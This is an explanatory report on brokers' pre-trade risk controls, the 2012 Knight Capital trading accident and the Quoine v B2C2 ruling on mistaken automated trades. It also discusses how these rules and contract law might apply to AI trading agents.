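Wedbush Securities paid $2.44 million the same year for letting customers control settings that the rule reserves for the broker. Wedbush had told the SEC in its 2010 comment letter that pre-trade filters "benefit the entire industry".

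Other cases have concerned surveillance rather than limits. In 2019 FINRA and several exchanges fined Credit Suisse $6.5 million, partly because it failed to monitor customers with direct market access for signs of manipulation.

The rule is meant to prevent such neglect. Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Some firms objected that a chief executive is rarely an expert in such systems. One predicted that brokers would have to hire consultants for $500,000 to $1 million a year. The SEC expected specialists to do most of the work and the chief executive to spend about five hours on it.

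According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings and advice for brokers, this certification is based on periodic tests of the controls. Such tests are better at finding controls that don't work than controls set at the wrong level. Merrill's system could have correctly rejected an order for 5,000,001 shares and still offered no real protection. To find that problem, somebody has to compare each limit with the stock's normal trading volume.

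### Orders from AI agents

The rule's requirements appear not to have changed since 2010. In July 2025 the SEC asked for comments on extending the rule's record-keeping, and PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025) describes the same controls and annual certification as in 2010.

The rule's text does not distinguish between orders by who or what produced them, so a broker must apply the same checks to an AI agent's order as to one a customer typed. But the SEC wrote the rule with professional trading firms in mind, and it is less clear what brokers owe ordinary customers who let an agent trade for them.

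In mid-2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, for the agency's position. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reported that they raised concerns about investor protection, brokers' responsibilities and the accountability of AI developers. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) linked the questions to new AI trading tools from Robinhood, a brokerage popular with small investors. Atkins does not appear to have answered publicly.

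FINRA has gone further, using its existing rules. It told brokers in 2024 that those rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. In December, Almazora (2026) reported in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that FINRA wanted brokers to tighten their controls on AI in the coming year. FINRA's annual oversight reports describe what its examiners look for but do not create new legal duties.

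The CFTC's staff took much the same position on derivatives in a December 2024 advisory, reminding firms that existing law applies when they use AI. The CFTC relies more on exchanges than the SEC does. Under principles it adopted in 2020, futures exchanges must put all electronic orders through their own pre-trade controls, so an AI agent's futures orders must pass those controls too.

Brokers must restrict access to approved people and accounts. In 2010 the SEC expected them to vet the people who would use their systems and confirm their identity. An agent that logs in with a customer's credentials may look exactly like the customer, and the release leaves open whether the broker would have to approve the agent too.

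The rule's financial checks also protect the broker more directly than the customer, since their stated purpose is to limit the broker's own exposure. Suppose a customer with $20,000 in cash asks an agent to "grow my savings", and the agent spends it all on one small company's shares in 40 orders of $500. Every order is small, close to the quoted price and fully paid for, so the broker's system has no reason to block any of them. The customer can't lose more than $20,000 because the account can't borrow, but no pre-trade check tests whether it is wise to put all of that money into one company.

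## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading in 2012

On the morning of August 1, 2012, a program at Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. Knight, based in Jersey City, traded shares for itself and executed orders for retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade. The firm accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares.

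The market access rule had applied to Knight for about a year. The most detailed account of the morning is the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted a penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange program that offered individual investors better prices. Regulators had approved it only a month before its August 1 launch, as Gandel (2012) noted in *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*. To let its customers take part, Knight had to change several systems, including SMARS, the router that split parent orders into child orders.

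SMARS still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers, where an order could activate it. As Power Peg sent out child orders, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the code once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

The move disabled the only thing that made Power Peg stop. Suppose a customer wants 500 shares and the router buys 100 at a time. The router should stop after five purchases, but without a working counter it keeps buying until somebody shuts it down.

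This flaw did no harm for seven years because no order activated the code. Then Knight's programmers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting, to switch on the code for the new program. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would start only the new code. Starting on July 27, staff installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake. The flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

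### Warnings before and after the opening

The first signs appeared at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system started sending a group of staff automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Other customers' orders, meant for trading before the opening, had triggered them. The system had sent 97 of these e-mails by the time the market opened at 9:30.

Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Even a careful reader might have missed their significance, because Knight had retired the Power Peg function nine years earlier, and a message that it was disabled could have seemed reassuring.

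When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information did not reach SMARS. On average, each of the 212 orders led to about 19,000 trades totaling 1.9 million shares. Soon after the incident, Bloomberg News's *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* cited two people briefed on it who said the old software had multiplied trades by a thousand. The SEC described code that kept sending orders and did not mention a fixed multiple.

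In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Shares of Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14 (Rexrode, 2012, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*).

Senior staff at Knight saw at the opening that something was wrong. Their main risk screen, PMON, showed a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account. Among other things, this account temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any customer order, which included every share Power Peg bought or sold beyond what a customer had asked for.

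Knight had given the 33 Account a limit of $2 million, but PMON did not display limits, so staff had to know the figure already. PMON sent no alerts, and its reports became late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. It showed only trades that had already taken place, so it could not stop an order. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which system was producing the positions building up there.

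People outside the firm had noticed too. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced) reports that the New York Stock Exchange's chief executive said the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening, and that some Knight employees had sent alarmed messages to managers. Of the steps in the earlier formula for reaction time, noticing the trouble took minutes, while deciding what to do and stopping it took most of the 45.

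Knight left the problem mainly to its technology staff, who searched for the cause while SMARS was still connected to the market. According to Bloomberg News's sources, the staff went through eight sets of software before finding it.

Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This is a common response when trouble follows an update, but here it made things worse. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag started Power Peg on those servers as well. If Knight's router spread orders evenly, about eight times as many new orders would now have activated the faulty code. The SEC did not report when staff made this change, so its account does not show how much of the loss the change caused.

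### What an automatic limit would have done

Knight ended the episode owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy. In 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares short, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. A gross limit, like the one on the 33 Account, adds the two together:

$3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion

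$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

At that pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about one second. If Knight had linked the limit to order entry, so that SMARS could send no more orders once the account reached the limit, the unwanted position would have stayed close to $2 million. Instead, it had grown to more than 3,000 times that amount by 10:15.

This calculation assumes that the position grew evenly, which it almost certainly didn't. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared the New York Stock Exchange's volume that morning with the average for the previous week. Volume was 12% higher in the first minute, 116% higher in the third and six times as high at its 9:58 peak. These figures include other firms' trading, but they suggest that Knight's position grew slowly at first. Even if the position had grown at a hundredth of its average pace, the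 account would have reached $2 million in about 80 seconds.

The 33 Account also held positions unrelated to Power Peg. These would have used up some of the limit, so a linked control would have acted sooner. They might also have triggered the control on ordinary days, and Knight might then have raised the limit to avoid interruptions. A limit of $100 million would still have stopped SMARS after about 40 seconds at the average pace.

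Knight's loss came to about 6.9% of its final position. The table applies that percentage to earlier stopping times, again assuming even growth.

| Trading stops after | Unwanted position | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 20 minutes | $3 billion | $204 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

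The losses in the upper rows are probably too high. Knight lost money partly because its own orders raised the prices of stocks it was buying and lowered the prices of stocks it was selling, and a smaller position would have moved prices less. According to *Slow Moving Capital and Trade Execution Costs*, a study of the incident's effect on trading conditions, prices rose by about 4% in stocks where Knight built large long positions and fell by about as much where it built large short ones. Prices took a day to return to normal.

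If a supervisor had disconnected SMARS after five minutes, once the exchange had called, the loss might therefore have been $50 million or less. That would still have seriously hurt a firm that earned $115 million in all of 2011, but Knight could probably have absorbed it.

Knight still held the shares after the orders stopped. The exchange reviewed trading in about 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, where prices had moved by 30% or more. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy Knight's unwanted shares at a discount. Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million and later put it at $461.1 million before tax (Knight Capital Group, 2012).

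Knight's own share price fell from $10.33 to $2.58 in two days. On August 6 a group of investors paid $400 million for preferred stock convertible into most of the company. Knight merged with one of them, the trading firm Getco, the following July.

Knight's orders caused some other investors to pay more or receive less for their trades, while others got better prices. *Slow Moving Capital and Trade Execution Costs* reports that large institutions' costs of trading the affected stocks remained higher for more than a week. Knight's statement that its clients "were not negatively affected" can therefore be true only of the customers whose orders it was handling.

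### The SEC's findings

In October 2013 the SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule in several ways, as well as rules on short selling. It fined Knight $12 million and required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

Knight checked for erroneous orders in the systems that received and managed customers' orders, before those orders reached SMARS, its order router. The customers' orders were sound, so they passed. The error arose inside SMARS, and the SEC found that Knight had no adequate check between SMARS and the market.

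In particular, Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. A simple check could have ensured that the child orders for a customer who wants 500 shares never added up to more than 500. In the earlier example, it would have blocked the sixth purchase. The check would have worked whatever caused the extra orders, so nobody would have needed to know that Power Peg existed.

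SMARS had one relevant control, which kept an order's price within 9.5% of the market price at the time the parent order arrived. But it did not apply to opening-auction orders that Knight received before the market opened, and all 212 orders were of this kind.

Knight also had no limit on its total exposure that would automatically block new orders. The SEC mentioned in a footnote that one of Knight's trading groups did automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit and loss limits. So the firm knew how to build such a control and had decided it was worth having in at least one part of the business.

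The SEC also found that staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Guidance mattered because shutting off SMARS, which handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, would have interrupted service to customers on the first day of a new program. The person who shut it off would have faced that disruption immediately, without knowing how large a loss the decision had prevented.

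Allspaw (2019), writing about how people respond to software failures, calls this a "sacrifice decision". He contrasts Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which chose to halt trading for about three hours in July 2015 after finding a fault. Commentators had criticised Knight for not stopping sooner, but a *New York Times* opinion piece treated the exchange's halt as an overreaction to an ordinary glitch. People who expect criticism either way have a reason to delay a shutdown while they look for the cause. A written rule, such as "disconnect any system that exceeds its limit and investigate afterwards", would have spared Knight's staff from having to justify a shutdown under pressure.

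Knight had reviewed its controls before the market access rule took effect and concluded that they complied. In that review, Knight listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but it did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. It also overlooked PMON's inability to block orders. Later reviews had the same gaps.

Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to produce live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a line to a checklist. Those repairs were reasonable, but Knight missed the chance to examine whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders unchecked.

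In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC treated this as a separate violation, but accepted that the wording was a drafting mistake and that the chief executive believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him. Correct wording would probably have changed nothing on August 1, because everyone who signed thought the controls were adequate and the reviews behind the certificate had not tested the controls that were inadequate.

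### Software fault or human decision

In Bloomberg's *Knight has 'all hands on deck' after $440 million bug* (2012), Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, called the cause "a bug, but a large bug" and added, "Technology breaks." In its quarterly filing, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), the firm called it a "technology issue" related to newly installed software.

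This view is partly right, because nobody at Knight chose to buy or sell any of these shares. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, people at the fund manager decided to sell 75,000 contracts, and the program sold them. Knight's customers wanted small trades and its staff wanted to complete them, but the software made trades that neither had asked for. The missing counter was also a defect. If it had still worked, the eighth server would have used an outdated method to fill 212 orders and then stopped.

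A bug explains why the unwanted trading began, but it explains much less about why the trading lasted 45 minutes. The size of the loss depended on decisions that people had made well beforehand. They had left unused code on live servers, changed it without testing it, reused its flag and installed its replacement without a second check. They had also relied on employees watching a screen to enforce a limit that a computer could have enforced. The day after the incident, Joyce explained it in terms of human behavior, saying "You cannot keep people from doing stupid things" in an interview that Rexrode quoted.

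By September, Knight's chief executive was calling operational risk the biggest threat to trading firms and said Knight would soon name a new risk officer, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012).

Allspaw had made a different objection soon after the SEC published its findings, in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). He argued that the SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules, and that a list of things people failed to do cannot explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. Engineers everywhere ignore automatic e-mails because most of them don't matter, and many would have tried returning to the last version that worked. He also suspected that phrases such as "reasonably designed" depend on the outcome, since the same controls would have seemed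 appropriate the day before the accident.

Much remains unknown about what staff were thinking. Allspaw asked what had convinced the technician that all eight servers had the new code, whether the same e-mails had appeared on earlier days, and whether anyone outside the technology team was directing the response. The SEC's account doesn't answer these questions or make clear who at Knight had the authority to disconnect SMARS.

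His argument is persuasive about the technician, the e-mails and the failed repair, but weaker on the missing automatic limit. It takes no hindsight to see that a limit that cannot stop an order depends entirely on the person watching it. The SEC had required brokers in 2010 to block orders that would exceed a preset limit, and Knight's existing shutdown for one trading group shows that the idea was familiar inside the firm. One reader commenting on the article similarly argued that the SEC had prescribed the necessary controls years in advance.

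Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, describe Knight's collapse as what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a normal accident. Perrow argued that some systems have so many parts interacting so quickly that serious failures are inevitable, even without obvious human error. He also warned that extra safety devices can complicate such systems and create new ways for them to fail.

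Knight's accident fits the first part of this description well. A discontinued function, a moved counter, a reused flag and a missed server were each fairly harmless alone. But if firms cannot find every such combination in advance, they have more reason to limit the damage from those they miss. Perrow's warning about safety devices is harder to apply to a cap on one account, because the cap is a simple control. The warning applies more strongly if many firms' limits trip at once, as in the Flash Crash, when automatic pauses left some shares without buyers.

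After Knight's accident, regulators and exchanges focused on ways to shut down trading. In September 2012, Markets Media reported, four US exchange operators said they would watch for unusually high volumes from their members and introduce kill switches. A switch at the exchange can help while a member's staff are still looking for the cause, though someone has to decide to use it.

Even careful firms can take a long time over that decision. Min and Borch studied Tyler Capital, a London trading firm with an unusually strong commitment to safety. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables through which the firm monitored its trading in Chicago. Staff received an automatic alert, followed a written procedure led by the head of trading and activated the kill switch, even though the trading system was still working normally. The process took almost 30 minutes. Min and Borch thought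 a critical failure would have brought a much faster response, but they concluded that firms may need both well-prepared people and comprehensive automated support. At Knight's average rate of loss, a 30-minute delay would have lost about $307 million.

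## Quoine v B2C2 and whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Shortly before midnight on April 19, 2017, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The sales took place on Quoine, an exchange in Singapore. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

American exchanges had cancelled extreme trades after the Flash Crash, and a few after Knight Capital's accident. Quoine's contract with its users gave it no right to do this, so it argued that the sales had never been binding because B2C2 must have known the buyers were making a mistake. But two programs had made the contracts without the knowledge of the people behind them, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. B2C2 won at trial in the Singapore International Commercial Court, in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), and won again by four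 judges to one in the Singapore Court of Appeal, in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

### A fallback price of 10 bitcoin

B2C2 was a market maker on 15 exchanges and earned the difference between its buying and selling prices. Maxime Boonen, one of its founders, wrote nearly all of its software. The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on each side of an exchange's order book, the list of waiting orders. If the book was nearly empty, the program could not calculate prices this way.

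Boonen could have made the program stop in that case, but he wanted it to run day and night without supervision, so he gave it fallback prices, which he called "deep prices". The fallback price for selling ether was 10 bitcoin each. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

He had thought about the price. An early version of the program used a price close to infinity, and a later version's price worked out at about 50 bitcoin. In June 2016 he cut it to 10, partly so that exchanges would not reject the order. He testified that the price had to be good enough that "B2C2 would not regret it" if somebody accepted it. He also capped how much ether the program could sell in one order, but not how much bitcoin it could receive. The program contained protections only for B2C2, not for the other party to a trade.

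### From a changed password to a forced purchase

Quoine was also the main market maker on its own exchange, doing around 98% of the market making. Its Quoter program read prices on other exchanges and placed orders to match. On April 13, Quoine changed the passwords of several critical systems and forgot to update the Quoter, which stopped placing orders for ether against bitcoin. The warning message for such failures was switched off, so nobody at Quoine noticed. The old orders were gradually filled over the next six days.

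Two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and Mr Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. To check whether they could repay it, the exchange constantly calculated the cost of buying the ether back from the sellers then in its order book. Suppose a customer borrows 100 ether when the price is 0.04 bitcoin each, or 4 bitcoin in total. If the only sellers left on Quoine are asking 0.08 bitcoin each, the exchange calculates a cost of 8 bitcoin and records a loss of 4, even though the price everywhere else is unchanged.

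At 11:31 p.m. Greenwich time, the exchange's program calculated that Pulsar could no longer cover its loan and began buying ether on Pulsar's behalf at the best available price, with no maximum. The first purchases were at 0.03949 bitcoin per ether. The program used up Quoine's last old offers at 0.04233, then took other traders' offers at between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin. At 11:52 it reached B2C2's offers at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin. A minute later it began closing out Tomita's loan too.

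In all, B2C2 sold 309.25 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the market rate, the ether was worth about 12.4 bitcoin. B2C2's program valued ether at $50 and bitcoin at $1,200 for its internal checks, and at those prices the firm received bitcoin worth $3.7 million for ether worth about $15,500. The trial judge counted seven trades and the appeal court 13, but they agreed on the totals. Pulsar's account held only 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange took more than 3,000 from it and left it with a negative balance, because nobody had programmed the exchange to check that customers owned what it was spending for them.

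The trial judge, Simon Thorley, listed several safeguards that would probably have protected Quoine. It could have stopped trading when the order book was empty, refused orders at abnormal prices, kept forced purchases within a price range or limited them to the customer's funds. Quoine's chief technology officer conceded that many of these steps had been possible. A 5% band around the usual rate, as in the earlier example of a broker's checks, would have blocked any purchase priced above 0.042 bitcoin.

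No person could have stepped in either. B2C2's two founders watched their trades only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., and the exchange did not contact borrowers before it bought on their behalf.

### Mistake without anyone present

Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine warned in a separate risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but both courts held that this warning was not part of the contract. Quoine added a clause allowing it to reverse abnormal trades that September, five months after the disputed trades.

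That left the law of mistake. Usually a contract stands even if one side has blundered, since otherwise nobody could rely on a deal. Singapore law makes two exceptions:

- At common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew it.
- In equity, a more flexible body of rules that judges developed to prevent injustice, a court may set a contract aside if the other side *ought* to have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably.

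An earlier Singapore case shows how the rule ordinarily applies. An online shop listed printers at the wrong price. A customer who realised the offer was too good to be true ordered some and told his friends, who also placed orders. The contracts were void because the buyers knew of the error when they ordered.

Nobody had such knowledge at 11:52 p.m. on April 19. B2C2 argued that only knowledge at the moment of contracting could count, which would have ended the case. The academics Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik later pointed out that this approach would make anyone who trades by program immune from the law of mistake. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor that night and ask whether they would have agreed to the price. Thorley found this artificial because the parties had chosen to trade without meeting.

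Thorley looked to the programmer's knowledge. He contrasted trading software with a kitchen blender. A cook who switches on a blender knows at that time what is in it and what it is for. The programmer of trading software decides, months or years before it runs, what it will do. So Thorley asked what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant code.

### The majority's test

The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed, but would also count anything the programmer, or the person running the program, learned up to the time of the contract. Otherwise a trader could discover a fault on an exchange, leave the program running to profit from it, and escape the consequences because the code was written before the discovery.

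The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake.

Both courts relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Such a program does only what its programmer has specified, so a court can trace a trade back to the person who set the price and ask why they chose it. The majority also stressed that the parties had agreed to trade without seeing the terms beforehand, and had not bargained for a right to review a trade before or after it happened.

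On the evidence, Boonen passed easily. He had set the fallback mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in an unknown market. He had not considered that an exchange might forcibly close borrowers' positions, and he learned of the Quoter's failure only after the trades. He knew an error somewhere was one possible reason for a trade at 10 bitcoin, but not that it was the only one. Thorley called his choice opportunistic but not sinister.

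The majority also upheld the trades because, in its view, Pulsar and Tomita's mistake was to assume that the exchange would function. They were not mistaken about the price, which followed from programs working as designed. The majority compared them to a buyer who overpays because of a third person's falsehood. The seller, who had no part in the falsehood, can keep the bargain.

The majority's test is workable for a program like Boonen's, but it is very hard to fail. Because of the words "only ever", a programmer who can name one remote but honest reason for a trade will probably pass. The test also favours programmers who don't think much about how their fallbacks might come into play. Thorley found that Boonen "did not turn his mind in any detail" to the circumstances, and this helped B2C2. In equity, a court can consider what a programmer *ought* to have known, which reduces this advantage,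 but it must also find unconscionable conduct, and thoughtlessness is rarely unconscionable.

B2C2 won only part of what it sought. Thorley declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself, whose price had risen steeply since the trades, and left the amount of damages for later. The appeal court also overturned his finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2.

### Lord Mance's dissent

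Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed with the majority that nobody was mistaken about a term in the strict sense and that the common law gave no relief. But he thought equity could give relief for any sufficiently fundamental mistake, and he proposed asking instead whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

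Mance's evidence was an e-mail Boonen sent to Quoine at 6:15 on the morning after the trades, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority thought the e-mail helped B2C2, since a man who had designed his program to exploit such a breakdown would not have been so surprised by one. That is a fair inference about Boonen's intentions in 2016. The e-mail is also strong evidence for Mance's point that anyone who looked at the trades would recognise an error. The two readings are compatible, and the judges disagreed over which of these facts should matter.

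Mance's main objection was that the majority had excluded the most useful evidence. In an ordinary dispute about mistake, a court looks at the state of the market when the parties made their contract. If the market price is 0.04 and somebody agrees to pay 10, the other side can hardly claim not to have noticed. By asking what Boonen knew in 2016, the majority set aside the state of the market in April 2017 simply because the parties had used computers, which Mance called "outworkers, not overlords." The majority's test could be met only if Boonen had foreseen this particular breakdown, which was impossible, or had believed that every trade at his price would be an error.

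He had answers to the obvious replies. Quoine had certainly been careless, but most mistakes involve some carelessness, and a digger might equally have cut the Quoter's cable without any fault on Quoine's part. Quoine could have protected itself with a better contract, but so could many victims of misrepresentation or duress, and the law still helps them. Reversing the trades also need not harm outsiders. If B2C2's program had already sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer, a court applying equity could refuse to undo the original trade. (It had in fact sold slightly under a third of it on nine other exchanges, but B2C2 did not argue that this prevented a reversal.)

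Mance found unconscionable conduct in B2C2's insistence on keeping the money once it knew of the mistake. He cited a case he had decided in England, in which the buyer of a car did nothing wrong until he refused to give back a valuable registration number that the seller had left on the car by mistake.

Mance's approach is harder to apply in less extreme cases. That night, other traders' programs sold ether to Pulsar at up to 1 bitcoin, 25 times the usual rate. Thorley could not tell exactly why they had raised their prices. A reasonable trader would probably call 1 bitcoin an error as well, but it is less clear whether they would say the same of 0.05 or 0.08. Traders who can't tell which sales a court would uphold may withdraw from a disorderly market when their trading is most needed. Some firms withdrew during the Flash Crash because they feared that exchanges would cancel their trades.

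This is a good reason for exchanges to publish a numerical threshold in advance, but a weaker reason to enforce a trade at 250 times the market rate, which any sensible threshold would rule out. On these facts, Mance seems to have had the stronger argument about fairness, while the majority gave traders a more predictable rule.

### When the programmer cannot predict the program

Thorley expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to "have a mind of its own". He and the appeal court confined their answer to deterministic programs.

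The majority's method worked because a person had typed the number 10 and could explain why. Determinism is therefore not quite the right dividing line. If an engineer fixes an AI model's internal settings and removes all randomness from how it picks its words, the model will give the same answer to the same input every time. That makes it deterministic by the courts' definition, yet its makers still can't say in advance what it will do in most situations. A simple program that waits a random number of seconds before placing a fixed order is not deterministic, but its programmer fully understands it.

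Suppose B2C2 had instead told an AI agent to keep offering ether on Quoine and avoid losses, and the agent, finding no other sellers, had asked for 10 bitcoin. The company that trained the model, the engineer who connected it to the exchange and the trader who wrote the instruction might each count as the programmer, but none of them chose the price. If a court applied the majority's test anyway, each could truthfully deny knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept that price. The trade would stand even more easily than it did in the real case, because the firm understood its system less.

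The extension to the time of the contract would help only if somebody had been paying attention. An agent might write in its log that no buyer with a working system would pay 10 bitcoin. If a trader read that entry before the sale and let the agent continue, the firm would have the necessary knowledge. If nobody read it until morning, a court would have to decide whether text in a log can count as the firm's own knowledge, as an employee's knowledge sometimes does. Quoine had urged the trial court to treat programs as the legal agents of their users, but Thorley declined to address that relationship.

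Mance's test avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on who wrote the program or how it works. A court would compare the price with the market and ask what a reasonable trader would have thought of it, whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI agent had set the price.

### Later law on automated contracts

Most later law starts with the easier question of whose act an automated act is. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, answers it in the official guide to its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which it adopted in July 2024 as a template for national legislation. The Model Law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, and a contract does not fail under it merely because no person reviewed the contract.

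Under Article 7, the parties can agree on who an automated system's act belongs to. If they haven't, it belongs to the person who uses the system to perform it, even if the result was unexpected. A court may identify that person by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, and doesn't need to ask what anyone was thinking. The guide describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own, so an AI agent can't be the responsible party.

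An optional provision, Article 8, comes close to Mance's position. A party can't rely on an automated act by the other side if two conditions hold:

1. The side whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the act.
2. The party relying on it knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the other side did not expect it.

In Quoine's case, the relevant act would be the forced purchase. Pulsar could hardly have expected to spend 3,000 bitcoin it didn't have, so the first condition seems to be met. The second is less certain because the article doesn't make clear when B2C2 should have known. B2C2 had no reason to suspect anything before the sale, but the problem was obvious by morning. The article also applies only where the parties haven't agreed otherwise, and B2C2 would have pointed to the clause that made filled orders irreversible.

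The drafters also considered a rule for establishing a person's state of mind when a system acts alone. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, much as the Singapore judges did. The drafters omitted the rule and left the question to judges, so a country that enacts the Model Law without Article 8 still has to choose between the majority's approach and Mance's.

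Some governments may adopt the new rules as part of a larger package. The Commonwealth's 2025 model law on digital trade covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal, and is partly meant to help members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. Businesses may also settle the question by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms drafted for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them. In 2025, the institute adopted separate rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers.

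In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, enacted by every state except New York, had already provided that two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the terms. A federal statute of 2000 also upholds such contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The official comments to the 1999 act discuss future programs that could learn and rewrite their own instructions, and suggest that courts could interpret "electronic agent" to include them.

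Neither statute resolves a dispute like Quoine's. The 1999 act has a special rule for an individual who makes an error while dealing with a program, but when two programs deal with each other, it generally leaves mistakes to ordinary contract law. That law may be more favorable to a company in Quoine's position. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the case law, allows relief for a mistake about a "basic assumption" of the deal, not only about a term. An assumption that the exchange was working might well qualify as one. The mistaken party must also not have taken on the risk of the mistake, and either the other side must have had reason to know of it or enforcement must be unconscionable.

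No court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether a user must honour a contract that an AI agent made in an unexpected way. The nearest well-known decision, from 2024, concerned a chatbot's careless statement rather than a contract it had made. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. When users authorise an agent's purchases in advance, a record of that permission may at least show which terms they accepted.

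### Is anyone responsible?

Rules of attribution determine who is bound by a trade, not who deserves blame for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody deserves blame for what some machines do. We hold people responsible for a machine, he reasoned, because they know how it will behave and can control it. But a machine that learns from experience may follow rules that its maker never wrote and its operator can't inspect. Blaming either of them for what it does would be unfair, and the machine itself can't be held responsible.

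B2C2's program does not fit Matthias's description, because it learned nothing and Boonen knew what it would do with an empty order book. Nobody foresaw the whole chain of events, but each event resulted from something a person had decided or overlooked. The hypothetical AI agent fits the description better. The responsibility gap would then have legal consequences too, because a rule that depends on somebody's knowledge gives no relief when nobody had that knowledge. The loss would stay with the side whose system had failed, however obvious the error was.

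Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, writing about autonomous weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), treated responsibility as a question of engineering standards. Society tolerates some risk of failure in what engineers build. If a product falls short of the accepted standard, the people who built or deployed it are at fault. If it meets the standard and still fails, there may be nobody to blame, but those who set the standard are answerable for it. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argued that responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technology, since it includes explaining what happened and putting it right as well as accepting blame.

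These replies fit the Quoine case well. Quoine could be at fault for running an exchange that could spend 3,000 bitcoin from an account holding 13.5, even if it didn't foresee B2C2's price. The same reasoning would apply to a firm that let an AI agent trade with no limit on price. It helps less in deciding whether B2C2 should keep the money, because one side's fault does not by itself entitle the other to a windfall.

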